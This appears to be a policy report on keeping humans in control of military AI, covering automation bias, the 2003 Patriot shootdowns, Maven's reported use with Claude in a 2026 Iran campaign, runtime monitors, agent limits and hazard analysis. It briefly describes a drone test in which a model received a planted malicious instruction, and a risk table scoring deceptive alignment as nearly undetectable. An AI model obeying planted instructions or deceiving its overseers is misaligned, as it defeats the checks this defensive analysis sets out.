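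Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with military participants. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

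On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

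Both groups appear to have rejected correct advice far more often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, but this probably isn't evidence of widespread distrust. The number of trials analysed is about what we would expect if every easy picture with AI advice was counted. If so, the percentages include trials in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets were responding to a label, and an agency that oversells its testing could mislead its own operators in the same way. The study also can't show that military training explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were students in a course rather than officers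 in a war, and they took part three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

The public sample came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little background relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. This pattern supports training operators, though a short introductory course might leave them with just enough knowledge to be overconfident.

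Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did realistic work. Little of this research concerns intelligence analysts. Hood's experiment with imagery analysts compared two ways of presenting advice, so it can't show whether analysts generally trust AI too much.

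*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), by a US Army War College researcher, repeats an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users pay less attention. As a hypothetical example, suppose one system is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so 4% of its outputs are uncaught errors. A better system is wrong 1% of the time, but its bored reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, so 0.9% of its outputs are uncaught errors. The better system is still safer for any one decision, but if its speed leads the agency to make 1,000 decisions instead of 100, the number of uncaught errors rises from 4 to 9.

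An agency can measure how attentive its reviewers are by putting known errors into their queue, as airport security does when it inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The agency would need to make sure that nobody could act on the planted errors.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three airmen.

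On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet had not answered an electronic request to identify itself. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, blamed a combination of failures, including overly broad criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the probable failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, and the battery's lack of a link to the wider air picture. The US Army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed if the crew had waited.

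On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the identification equipment, how air-defence units shared information, and a largely automatic operating procedure whose operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that routinely defaulted to the automatic settings.

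The crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado had a minute, which was long enough to hold fire, but they had no independent information that might have made them doubt the classification. Waiting also seemed dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit them.

People can make the same kind of mistake without any automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI could have helped by flagging contradictions, but he opposes letting it make lethal decisions in ground combat because it can't judge intent or context. His case better supports adding an independent check than relying on human judgment alone.

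### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise those targets. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

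Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each potential target, and a user can compare available weapons and order a strike from the same screen, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. Staff can use language models to query the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that in Iran the system proposed targets with coordinates and priorities, recommended weapons, and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

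Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, RTÉ reports. His assurance would be more informative if it included how long those humans had for each decision. That figure isn't public, but the number of people needed for a given standard of review can be calculated. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, so finishing in one day would require about 21 reviewers working 24 hours without a break.

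| Targets a day | Hours of review | Reviewers working without pause | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 7 | 19 |
| 500 | 250 | 11 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 21 | 63 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 105 | 313 |

The first two rows show the pace the campaign settled into after three weeks, according to CSIS figures quoted in Al-Monitor (2026). The last row shows a daily total that Maven has reportedly made possible.

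An armed force can find 63 reviewers if it wants to. The most efficient American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war had more than 2,000 staff. But part of Maven's appeal is that it needs fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using it matched that cell's performance with about 20 people. If they did nothing else during a twelve-hour shift, 20 people could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets.

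Targeting can become faster without people giving it less thought. Planners can review fixed targets such as bases before a war starts. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, says that analysts once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, so a tool that does the collecting could leave more time for judgment. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

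### The school at Minab

One of the strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while some later reports estimate that 120 children did. Within a week, an initial US assessment indicated that American forces were responsible, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The forces had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, at least partly because their intelligence was out of date.

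Such a target would normally go through several checks. Military lawyers scrutinise CENTCOM's target list, which the military has compiled over decades. People recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack, and if they notice an anomaly, they can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes this process and says it is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that US forces had in recent years begun to rely on multiple intelligence sources and on teams that advise on the civilian surroundings.

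An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the targeting system, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database. According to a CNN report relayed by Common Dreams, three sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated target data shortly before the attack, for the sake of "expediency".

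The analyst had noticed and understood the problem, but the information did not reach the people who decided on the strike. More time per target would not have helped a reviewer who saw only the old database entry. Comparing recent and older satellite images might have helped, because they showed new walls and a separate entrance. An internet search might also have helped, because the school appeared in public business listings.

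The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites critics who claim that overreliance on AI caused targeting errors in the campaign. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people for the Minab strike. Public evidence supports their account of the error's origin, since the error was years old when the war began. It doesn't rule out that AI contributed in another way, such as by ranking the site highly or encouraging a pace at which commanders ignored warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that CENTCOM declined to say whether AI had a role. In *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what part Claude had played.

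An independent investigation delivered its findings to CENTCOM in April, but the Pentagon had not published them when CNN reported on the case in July. It had also not ordered the usual third stage of review, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official said the investigation replaced that stage. CNN's sources said only a few officers could see what investigators had learned in interviews, so commanders who were still ordering strikes could not use it to avoid a similar mistake.

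### Whether human oversight can keep pace

Bailey predicted in 2023 that human review would not keep up with AI. Simple arithmetic supports this if people have to check every action, because an agency may be able to double a system's output just by adding computers, but would then need twice as many trained reviewers. The agency could instead limit its actions to the proposals its reviewers have time to examine. That would put it at a military disadvantage if the enemy didn't slow down too, so commanders will be tempted to keep the approval step but shorten it, for example to 20 seconds per target, which would let one person approve 1,000 targets in under six hours.

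Sources disagree about whether any armed force has approved the outputs of an AI targeting system within seconds. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers spent as little as 20 seconds reviewing each output before approving it, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of approvals within seconds, which concerned Israel's Lavender system in Gaza, were probably incorrect. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, setting a stricter confidence threshold would have changed more than giving each officer more time.

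An agency could review a sample of a system's actions instead of all of them. This works well for large amounts of reversible work, such as translation. If 5% of translations contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and staff can then correct the program. Sampling is much less likely to prevent a particular harmful strike. If one of 1,000 planned strikes would hit a school and reviewers examine 50 at random, they have a 5% chance of examining that one.

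Commanders can also approve a class of action in advance, such as attacking any launcher in a certain forest before nightfall. The system then identifies which objects belong to that class. In the earlier forest search example, only 19 of the detector's 119 flags were correct, so approving the class would have meant attacking about 100 things that weren't launchers. The same weakness led to the Tornado's loss, because the computer misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the battery's crew applied the rules for that class. Approval by class is safer where misidentification is very unlikely and few civilians are nearby.

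Reviewing a whole plan beforehand gives people time to think, but the plan can become outdated. The Minab compound was probably on a list that planners had approved long before the war. Approvals should therefore expire after a set time, or sooner if, for example, a new image shows construction at the site. An AI system's plans are also harder to check than its identifications. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful one may rest on a spurious correlation.

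Bailey's prediction is therefore most convincing for lethal actions that an agency refuses to slow down, and much less convincing for reversible work such as drafting and translation.

### Who else can switch a system off

A system's supplier, as well as its operator, may be able to stop or change it. NSPM-11 has a clause against unapproved changes, but what a supplier could do depends largely on where the model runs. If an agency sends its prompts to the supplier's computers, the supplier can cut off access or replace the model at any time. If the agency runs a copy on its own closed network, the supplier can't stop or change it unless the contract allows for a remote connection or a licence that expires, though the supplier can still refuse to provide updates and repairs. An agency with an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely but has to maintain it without help.

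Anthropic had leverage in its dispute with the Pentagon because the department had no ready substitute for Claude. CSIS reports that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks and had supplied all of Maven's language-model functions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said he couldn't easily "turn on a few other models" because integrating them takes a lot of work. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

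The Pentagon has since reduced this dependence. On 1 May, it raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match. An agency that switches models during a crisis may therefore have to use one that nobody has tested for the task.

Palantir has separate control because its software determines which data reach the language model and how the results appear on the screen. An update to the platform could therefore change what operators see without any change to the model. An agency should test such updates before installing them and keep a list of everyone who can send commands to the system remotely.

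An organisation that uses an AI system should practise working without it, since Pfaff warns that people lose skills they have handed over to AI. If a targeting cell has only 20 people because Maven does the work of 2,000 others, its commander can order Maven switched off at any time, but will be reluctant to do so in the middle of a war.

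## Automatic limits on what a system can do

When a person can't step in fast enough, as with the operator who had six munitions and a jammed link, a program has to enforce the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio to pull out. Auto GCAS, an automatic system that predicts collisions with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

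Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller when the system nears a forbidden state. The controller in 2016 was a human pilot, but it could also be a neural network.

### Monitor, backup and switching rule

Suppose a drone must not cross the edge of the area where its commander has allowed it to search. Many times a second, its computer repeats these steps:

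1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as to keep flying at the same speed.
2. The monitor predicts where the drone would be a moment later if it followed that command.
3. The monitor calculates whether a backup controller could still keep the drone inside the boundary from there. The backup is simple enough for engineers to verify, and in this case it just brakes as hard as it can.
4. If the backup could still do so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, a switch gives control to the backup.
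5. Once the drone is clear of the boundary, the monitor can return control to the complex controller.

The third step is necessary because a system can still be within its limits when it is too late to stop it from crossing them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) therefore uses two limits. The backup takes over at the inner limit, and if the aircraft crosses the outer one, the runtime assurance has failed.

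This design lets an agency enforce a boundary without explaining or verifying the complex controller. Developers can retrain a neural network every week without repeating the proof for the monitor and backup. The Boeing 777 uses a related design. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it has a complex controller and a secondary one, based on the older 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the simpler design's limits.

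The proof covers only faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the system stays safe only if the monitor's switching logic and the backup run correctly. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor controller. A drone that has to brake at the boundary every ten seconds will stay inside it but search little of the forest.

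### The barrier condition

Suppose the drone is flying straight at the boundary at v = 20 m/s. It can brake at a = 5 m/s², and it takes τ = 0.5 seconds for a braking command to have any effect. The distance it needs is

vτ + v²/(2a) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

so the monitor must act when the drone is 50 metres away. If it waits until 45 metres, the drone will cross the boundary at about 7 m/s and stop 5 metres beyond it. If the delay is really a full second, the drone will stop 10 metres beyond the boundary even though the monitor acted at 50. For this reason, ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

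Full braking at the last moment is abrupt, and many newer monitors intervene gradually. They use a function h(x), where x is the state of the system (here, the drone's position and speed) and h(x) ≥ 0 marks the safe states. For the drone, h can be the distance to the boundary minus the distance it needs to stop. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where dh/dt is the rate of change of h and α is a positive number that the designers choose. In words, the safety margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. If the condition always holds, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never falls below zero for a drone that starts in a safe state.

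At a steady 20 m/s, the drone's margin shrinks by 20 metres every second. If α is 0.5 per second, the condition allows this speed only while h is at least 40 metres, so the monitor starts to slow the drone 90 metres from the boundary. If α is 2 per second, the monitor starts 60 metres from the boundary and has to slow the drone more sharply.

*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the general theorem behind this method. A function qualifies only if, in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies the condition. Distance to the boundary would not qualify on its own, because no command can stop a drone that is one metre away and approaching at 20 m/s before it crosses.

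Finding a good function is much harder for a real aircraft than for this drone. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that engineers can calculate a fixed safe region in advance, which reduces the computation the monitor's checks need, but for complicated dynamics such a region leaves out many states from which the backup could recover. The monitor then intervenes when it doesn't need to.

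### When the position reading is wrong

If the drone's navigation system places it 15 metres farther from the boundary than it really is, the monitor will act at a reading of 50 metres, when the true distance is 35. The drone will then cross the boundary at about 12 m/s and stop 15 metres beyond it, even though the mathematics is correct for the position the monitor was given.

If engineers know that the error never exceeds 5 metres, they can have the monitor act at 55 metres. Jamming or a damaged sensor can produce larger errors, so ASTM also requires a component that checks readings before the monitor uses them. The component can reject a position that jumps 15 metres in a tenth of a second, because a drone flying at 20 m/s can't move that far in that time. An error that grows by 10 centimetres a second would be much harder to catch, and would reach 15 metres in two and a half minutes.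 *Information Control Barrier Functions* (2024) instead applies the barrier condition to navigation, steering a vehicle so that its sensor data always give a single position estimate.

Limits based on objects are more fragile than limits based on coordinates, because the monitor needs a classifier to identify the objects. Adding a second copy of the same classifier helps little. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the monitor-and-backup design to perception, notes that copies of learned components tend to have the same faults, and that different algorithms or types of sensor share fewer of them.

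### Flight tests with learned controllers

The best-known tests used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Neural networks and other learned programs first controlled its flight in December 2022, as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The last tests were mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

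The X-62A had several layers of protection. Its "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor over 200 limits, and The Air Current reports that they stayed unchanged when the aircraft received new computers for machine learning. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI. The developers also trained and tested the AI to avoid collisions, stay within the aircraft's limits and follow combat training rules, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

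The pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, and according to a DARPA video quoted by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. The Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop who won, but it matters more to other agencies that neither Kohler nor DefenseScoop reports how often the safety trips intervened. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the AI flew safely by itself or the monitor kept correcting it. The results show that a team can change learned software quickly on a real fighter when the limits around it stay fixed. That matters because the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulations, according to the programme's manager (DARPA, 2023).

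Later flights have gone beyond dogfighting. In the HAVE HEAT campaign, an AI agent on the X-62A made 27 intercepts over eight flights using a live infrared sensor, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. Learned agents had also flown the XQ-58A, a large drone with no safety pilot on board, in July 2023. Its protections included a command limiter and trips that disabled the agent if it exceeded speed or altitude limits (Thomas, 2024).

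In September 2024, the X-62A flew with a monitor based on barrier functions. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it over five flights with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. The monitor blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and gave the backup more weight as the aircraft approached a limit. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between its limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both. It also stayed out of the forbidden airspace in every boundary test they describe.

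Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, but the aircraft briefly exceeded its limit of 4 g by fractions of a g. The monitor never commanded more than 4 g. The overshoots happened because the monitor modeled the aircraft's response to a command as a simple lag, and the real response is much more complicated. If 4 g had been an outer limit in ASTM's sense, each overshoot would have counted as a failure. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin, which would probably fix this problem.

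These flights are good evidence that such a monitor can run on a fighter, but weaker evidence that it would work with AI, because a learned controller may make stranger mistakes than a test pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) puts a similar monitor over a neural network, but on a simulated X-62A. Test conditions can also be much easier than those in war. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test, assumes daylight, preplanned flights and no adversary.

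### Limits for software agents

An agency can limit the actions of an AI agent that works with files and messages. The limits should be in the software that carries out the agent's requests, so that they hold whatever the language model writes. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never order more than three satellite passes", is weaker because the model may not follow it.

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports a test of each kind of protection on real drones that a language model could command through a server. In the first test, a script ordered a flying drone to a point 30 metres outside its permitted area. The server rejected the order, and the drone held its position and then landed normally. In the second, the model received a planted malicious instruction and refused to follow it, so the drone never armed. Each test was run only once, but the server's result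 is more reassuring because the server can apply the same check to every command, while a model that refuses once may comply the next time.

In the launcher case, an agency might set these limits for an agent that orders satellite passes:

| Limit | Rule for the agent | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the access the task needs) | It can view images of one region and request passes over it, until the task ends | It can still misread the images |
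| Approval for irreversible steps | A person must approve any request that takes a satellite away from another user | A hurried person may approve without checking |
| Spending and time caps | It can order three passes a day and run for two hours | Ten copies could order thirty passes unless they share a cap |
| Logging | A separate program records every request and result, and the agent can't edit the record | The record helps only after the event |
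| Rollback | Staff can restore any file the agent has changed | Nobody can take back a message that someone has read |

Delaying a step can make it reversible. If the server holds each satellite request for ten minutes before sending it, staff can cancel a bad one with little disruption. Small steps can also add up, so the agency needs a limit on the total as well as on each request. Postponing one image of a border area may not matter, but postponing fifty could hide a troop movement.

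### Why a judgment has no safe state

ASTM defines a safe state as one in which the system is within acceptable limits, so someone has to set those limits. This is fairly easy for a flight path. A few measurements give the aircraft's position and motion, the laws of physics can be used to predict its path over the next few seconds, and a line on a map separates permitted positions from forbidden ones.

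Suppose instead that a language model writes, "The vehicle in the clearing is likely a mobile missile launcher." To use the barrier condition, engineers would need a function that is negative whenever this sentence is dangerous, and they would have to compute it before anyone read the sentence. But whether the sentence is true depends on what is in the clearing, which is what the agency is trying to find out. Even if engineers knew whether it was true, they could not tell from that alone whether it was dangerous, because a true sentence can lead to a strike beside an occupied clinic and a false one does no harm if nobody acts on it.

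There is no trusted backup either. If a program deletes a doubtful warning, the commander may miss a real attack. If it replaces the warning with "there is not enough evidence to judge", that judgment may also be wrong.

An agency can automatically limit the form of a draft and where it goes. A program can hold back a draft that cites a report missing from the agency's catalogue, or block an alert about a possible launcher from going to the targeting cell unless it has a second source. A draft that passes both checks may still be wrong, so an analyst has to read it.

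### When stopping is dangerous

The drone's backup works if the drone can hover safely once it has stopped. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a backup that flies it in safe circles. Even a well-chosen manoeuvre can be harmful at the wrong moment. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Auto GCAS must not take over during a landing or aerial refuelling, or when a system it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it pull the aircraft down into the ground. Pilots can turn it off, and one said that a single false recovery would probably lead them to do so, leaving them with no protection.

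In air defence, holding fire can be as deadly as continuing to fire. If a battery defending a base holds fire, an incoming missile may kill the people it is there to protect. If the battery keeps firing with a faulty classifier, it may shoot down friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. By contrast, when a loitering munition that hunts launchers holds fire, a launcher may escape, but the munition kills nobody by mistake.

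The right fallback therefore depends on the threat at that moment. Suppose a monitor detects inconsistent results from a battery's classifier, and a restart takes two minutes. If nothing is approaching, the crew should stop and restart it. If twelve objects are approaching and the first will arrive in 40 seconds, a restart would leave the base undefended when the first one arrives. Manual control would help only if the crew were already following the situation closely enough to react in time.

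Another option is a narrower automatic rule, such as firing only at objects falling steeply towards the base, faster than any aircraft can fly. This would spare most friendly aircraft but let slower cruise missiles through. If the tracking is wrong, the system could also misclassify a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, as the Patriot system did with the F/A-18.

Designers also need to know what triggers a shutdown. Five minutes offline in every 1,000 hours may do little harm if shutdowns happen at random, but if a crowded radar picture causes them, they will happen during the heaviest attacks. Directive 3000.09 exempts many human-supervised base defences from senior review, so the Pentagon's top officials may never examine how such a system shuts down. Testers should force a shutdown during a simulated raid and count how many missiles get through.

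## Finding possible failures before they happen

A monitor can keep a drone inside a boundary only if someone has thought to set that boundary. Engineers look for possible dangers on paper before anyone uses a system, and three of their methods suit an agency buying AI. Failure modes and effects analysis examines the system's parts, system-theoretic process analysis examines the decisions that control it, and a pre-mortem starts from an imagined disaster.

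### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a description of a system's design and produces a ranked table of the ways its parts could fail. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the steps:

1. List what each part has to do.
2. List the ways each function could go wrong, called failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
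4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the checks that could catch the failure, and score them from 1 (very likely to catch it) to 10 (very unlikely).
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

These are invented entries for the launcher case:

| Part | Failure mode | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Priority number |
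|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite link | Delivers a blank image | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Targeting screen | Shows another target's coordinates | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Detector | Misses a launcher in a field | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| Detector | Flags a logging lorry | 10 | 6 | 5 | 300 |

Filling in the table makes people think about every part, but its ranking is unreliable. A blank image and a strike on the wrong coordinates both score 20. Raising the detection score for the missed launcher from 8 to 9 would move that failure to the top with 324, and nobody can judge these things that finely. An agency should therefore examine every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its priority number.

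Anyone using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) should also check whether a high detection score means that a failure is easy or hard to detect. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a scale on which 5 means that controls will very probably detect the cause. Multiplying by that score when ranking failures gives higher priority to those that are easier to detect.

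*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI by adding failures in data, tools and human organisation and, where several agents work together, failures of communication and unplanned collective behaviour. Some AI failures are very hard to score. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes an example that scores deceptive alignment, a failure of alignment training in which the model only appears to share its developers' aims. The example attributes the failure to training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and gives it catastrophic severity, a low but non-zero likelihood and an extremely low chance of detection. No past cases support the likelihood score. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out that catastrophic loss of control over AI has never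 happened, so there is no historical rate.

### STPA, worked through the launcher case

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a US Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front, as planned, and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software instead fired a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody had known it would do this.

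STPA starts with a description of the whole system, including its people and procedures, and produces requirements. Analysts can trace each requirement back to a loss that the agency wants to prevent.

Analysts first agree on the losses, then on the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The launcher case has two obvious losses: civilians or friendly troops die in a strike (L1), or an enemy launcher fires and kills people (L2). In the matching hazards, the target list includes something that isn't a launcher (H1) or omits a launcher within range (H2). Reversing H1 gives a first requirement, that the list must contain only launchers.

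The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information comes back. The commander gives the targeting cell its rules and receives target lists and strike results. The cell uses the analyst's assessments to add vehicles to the list or remove them. The analyst instructs the drafting agent, which orders satellite passes, runs the detector and returns a draft. The drawing shows a gap, because strike results go to the commander but not to the analyst, who may never find out if the detector keeps wrongly flagging lorries.

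**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Here the action is keeping a vehicle on the target list:

| Kind | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The cell doesn't list a launcher that is preparing to fire | H2 |
| Provided when unsafe | The cell lists a logging lorry | H1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The cell lists a launcher only after it has fired | H2 |
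| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The cell keeps a clearing on the list after the launcher has left and a lorry has parked there | H1 |

**Scenarios.** Finally, analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. The last action could happen if the server that delivers new images fails and the cell's screen keeps showing the morning's picture of a launcher. Analysts would then require the screen to show the age of every image and the software to suspend any target whose latest image is more than 30 minutes old.

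The cell could also list a logging lorry as a launcher even when nothing is broken. Suppose a radio operator says that "the long vehicle is in the clearing". The language model, which already has the detector's flag in its prompt, translates this as "the launcher is in the clearing". The draft cites the flag and the message as two independent sources, and the analyst accepts this and releases the assessment under the two-source rule. But the operator's words fit a lorry just as well as a launcher, so the message adds no evidence to the flag. The probability of a launcher is still about 16%, as it was after the flag alone. An independent message would have raised it to 66%.

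Leveson and Thomas call a controller's picture of the world its process model, whether the controller is a person or a program. In this scenario, the AI's process model and the analyst's contain the same error, so the analyst's review can't catch it, and a more accurate detector would not remove the problem. The software must therefore translate each message without access to results from other sources, and the analyst must be able to see the original wording.

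Writing scenarios takes imagination, and beginners often get stuck. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find what is missing.

### The pre-mortem

A pre-mortem needs only a plan and the people who know it well. The leader asks them to imagine that the plan has failed, and each person privately writes down reasons why. They read their reasons aloud without debate, and the group then sorts them and decides what to change. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends the method because too many people are reluctant to voice doubts during planning.

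For the launcher system, the leader might say, "It is next March, and we have hit a school bus. What happened?" A translator might write that the local word for "launcher" also means "crane". An engineer might write that the supplier updated the language model and it began to write "likely" where it used to write "possibly". Either person might have known this for months without an occasion to mention it.

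The evidence for pre-mortems mostly concerns confidence. In *The premortem*, Collins describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons. Confidence also rose most in the pre-mortem group after the students thought of solutions. The experiment doesn't establish that this group's final confidence was better founded. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US nuclear facilities, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and concluded that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks.

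Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used pre-mortems on national security strategy, warn that the results may leak or that participants may use the exercise to weaken a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. This may encourage frankness, but without a record, an inspector investigating a bad strike could not find out whether anyone had predicted it. For an AI system, a classified list of the possible reasons for failure, without participants' names, would be a better compromise.

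### How many hazards each method finds

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Some results fit the claim about scenarios. On an unmanned Japanese spacecraft, STPA found everything that an older method had found, along with further design flaws and software errors, according to lecture slides by Kim. In the best-known military case, analysts found so many ways the American ballistic missile defence system could launch an interceptor by accident that deployment was delayed by six months.

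Other comparisons are less favourable:

- Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to an AI image generator. For the preparation of training data, each produced 22 entries. For combining the generator with other models, FMEA produced 14 and STPA 16.
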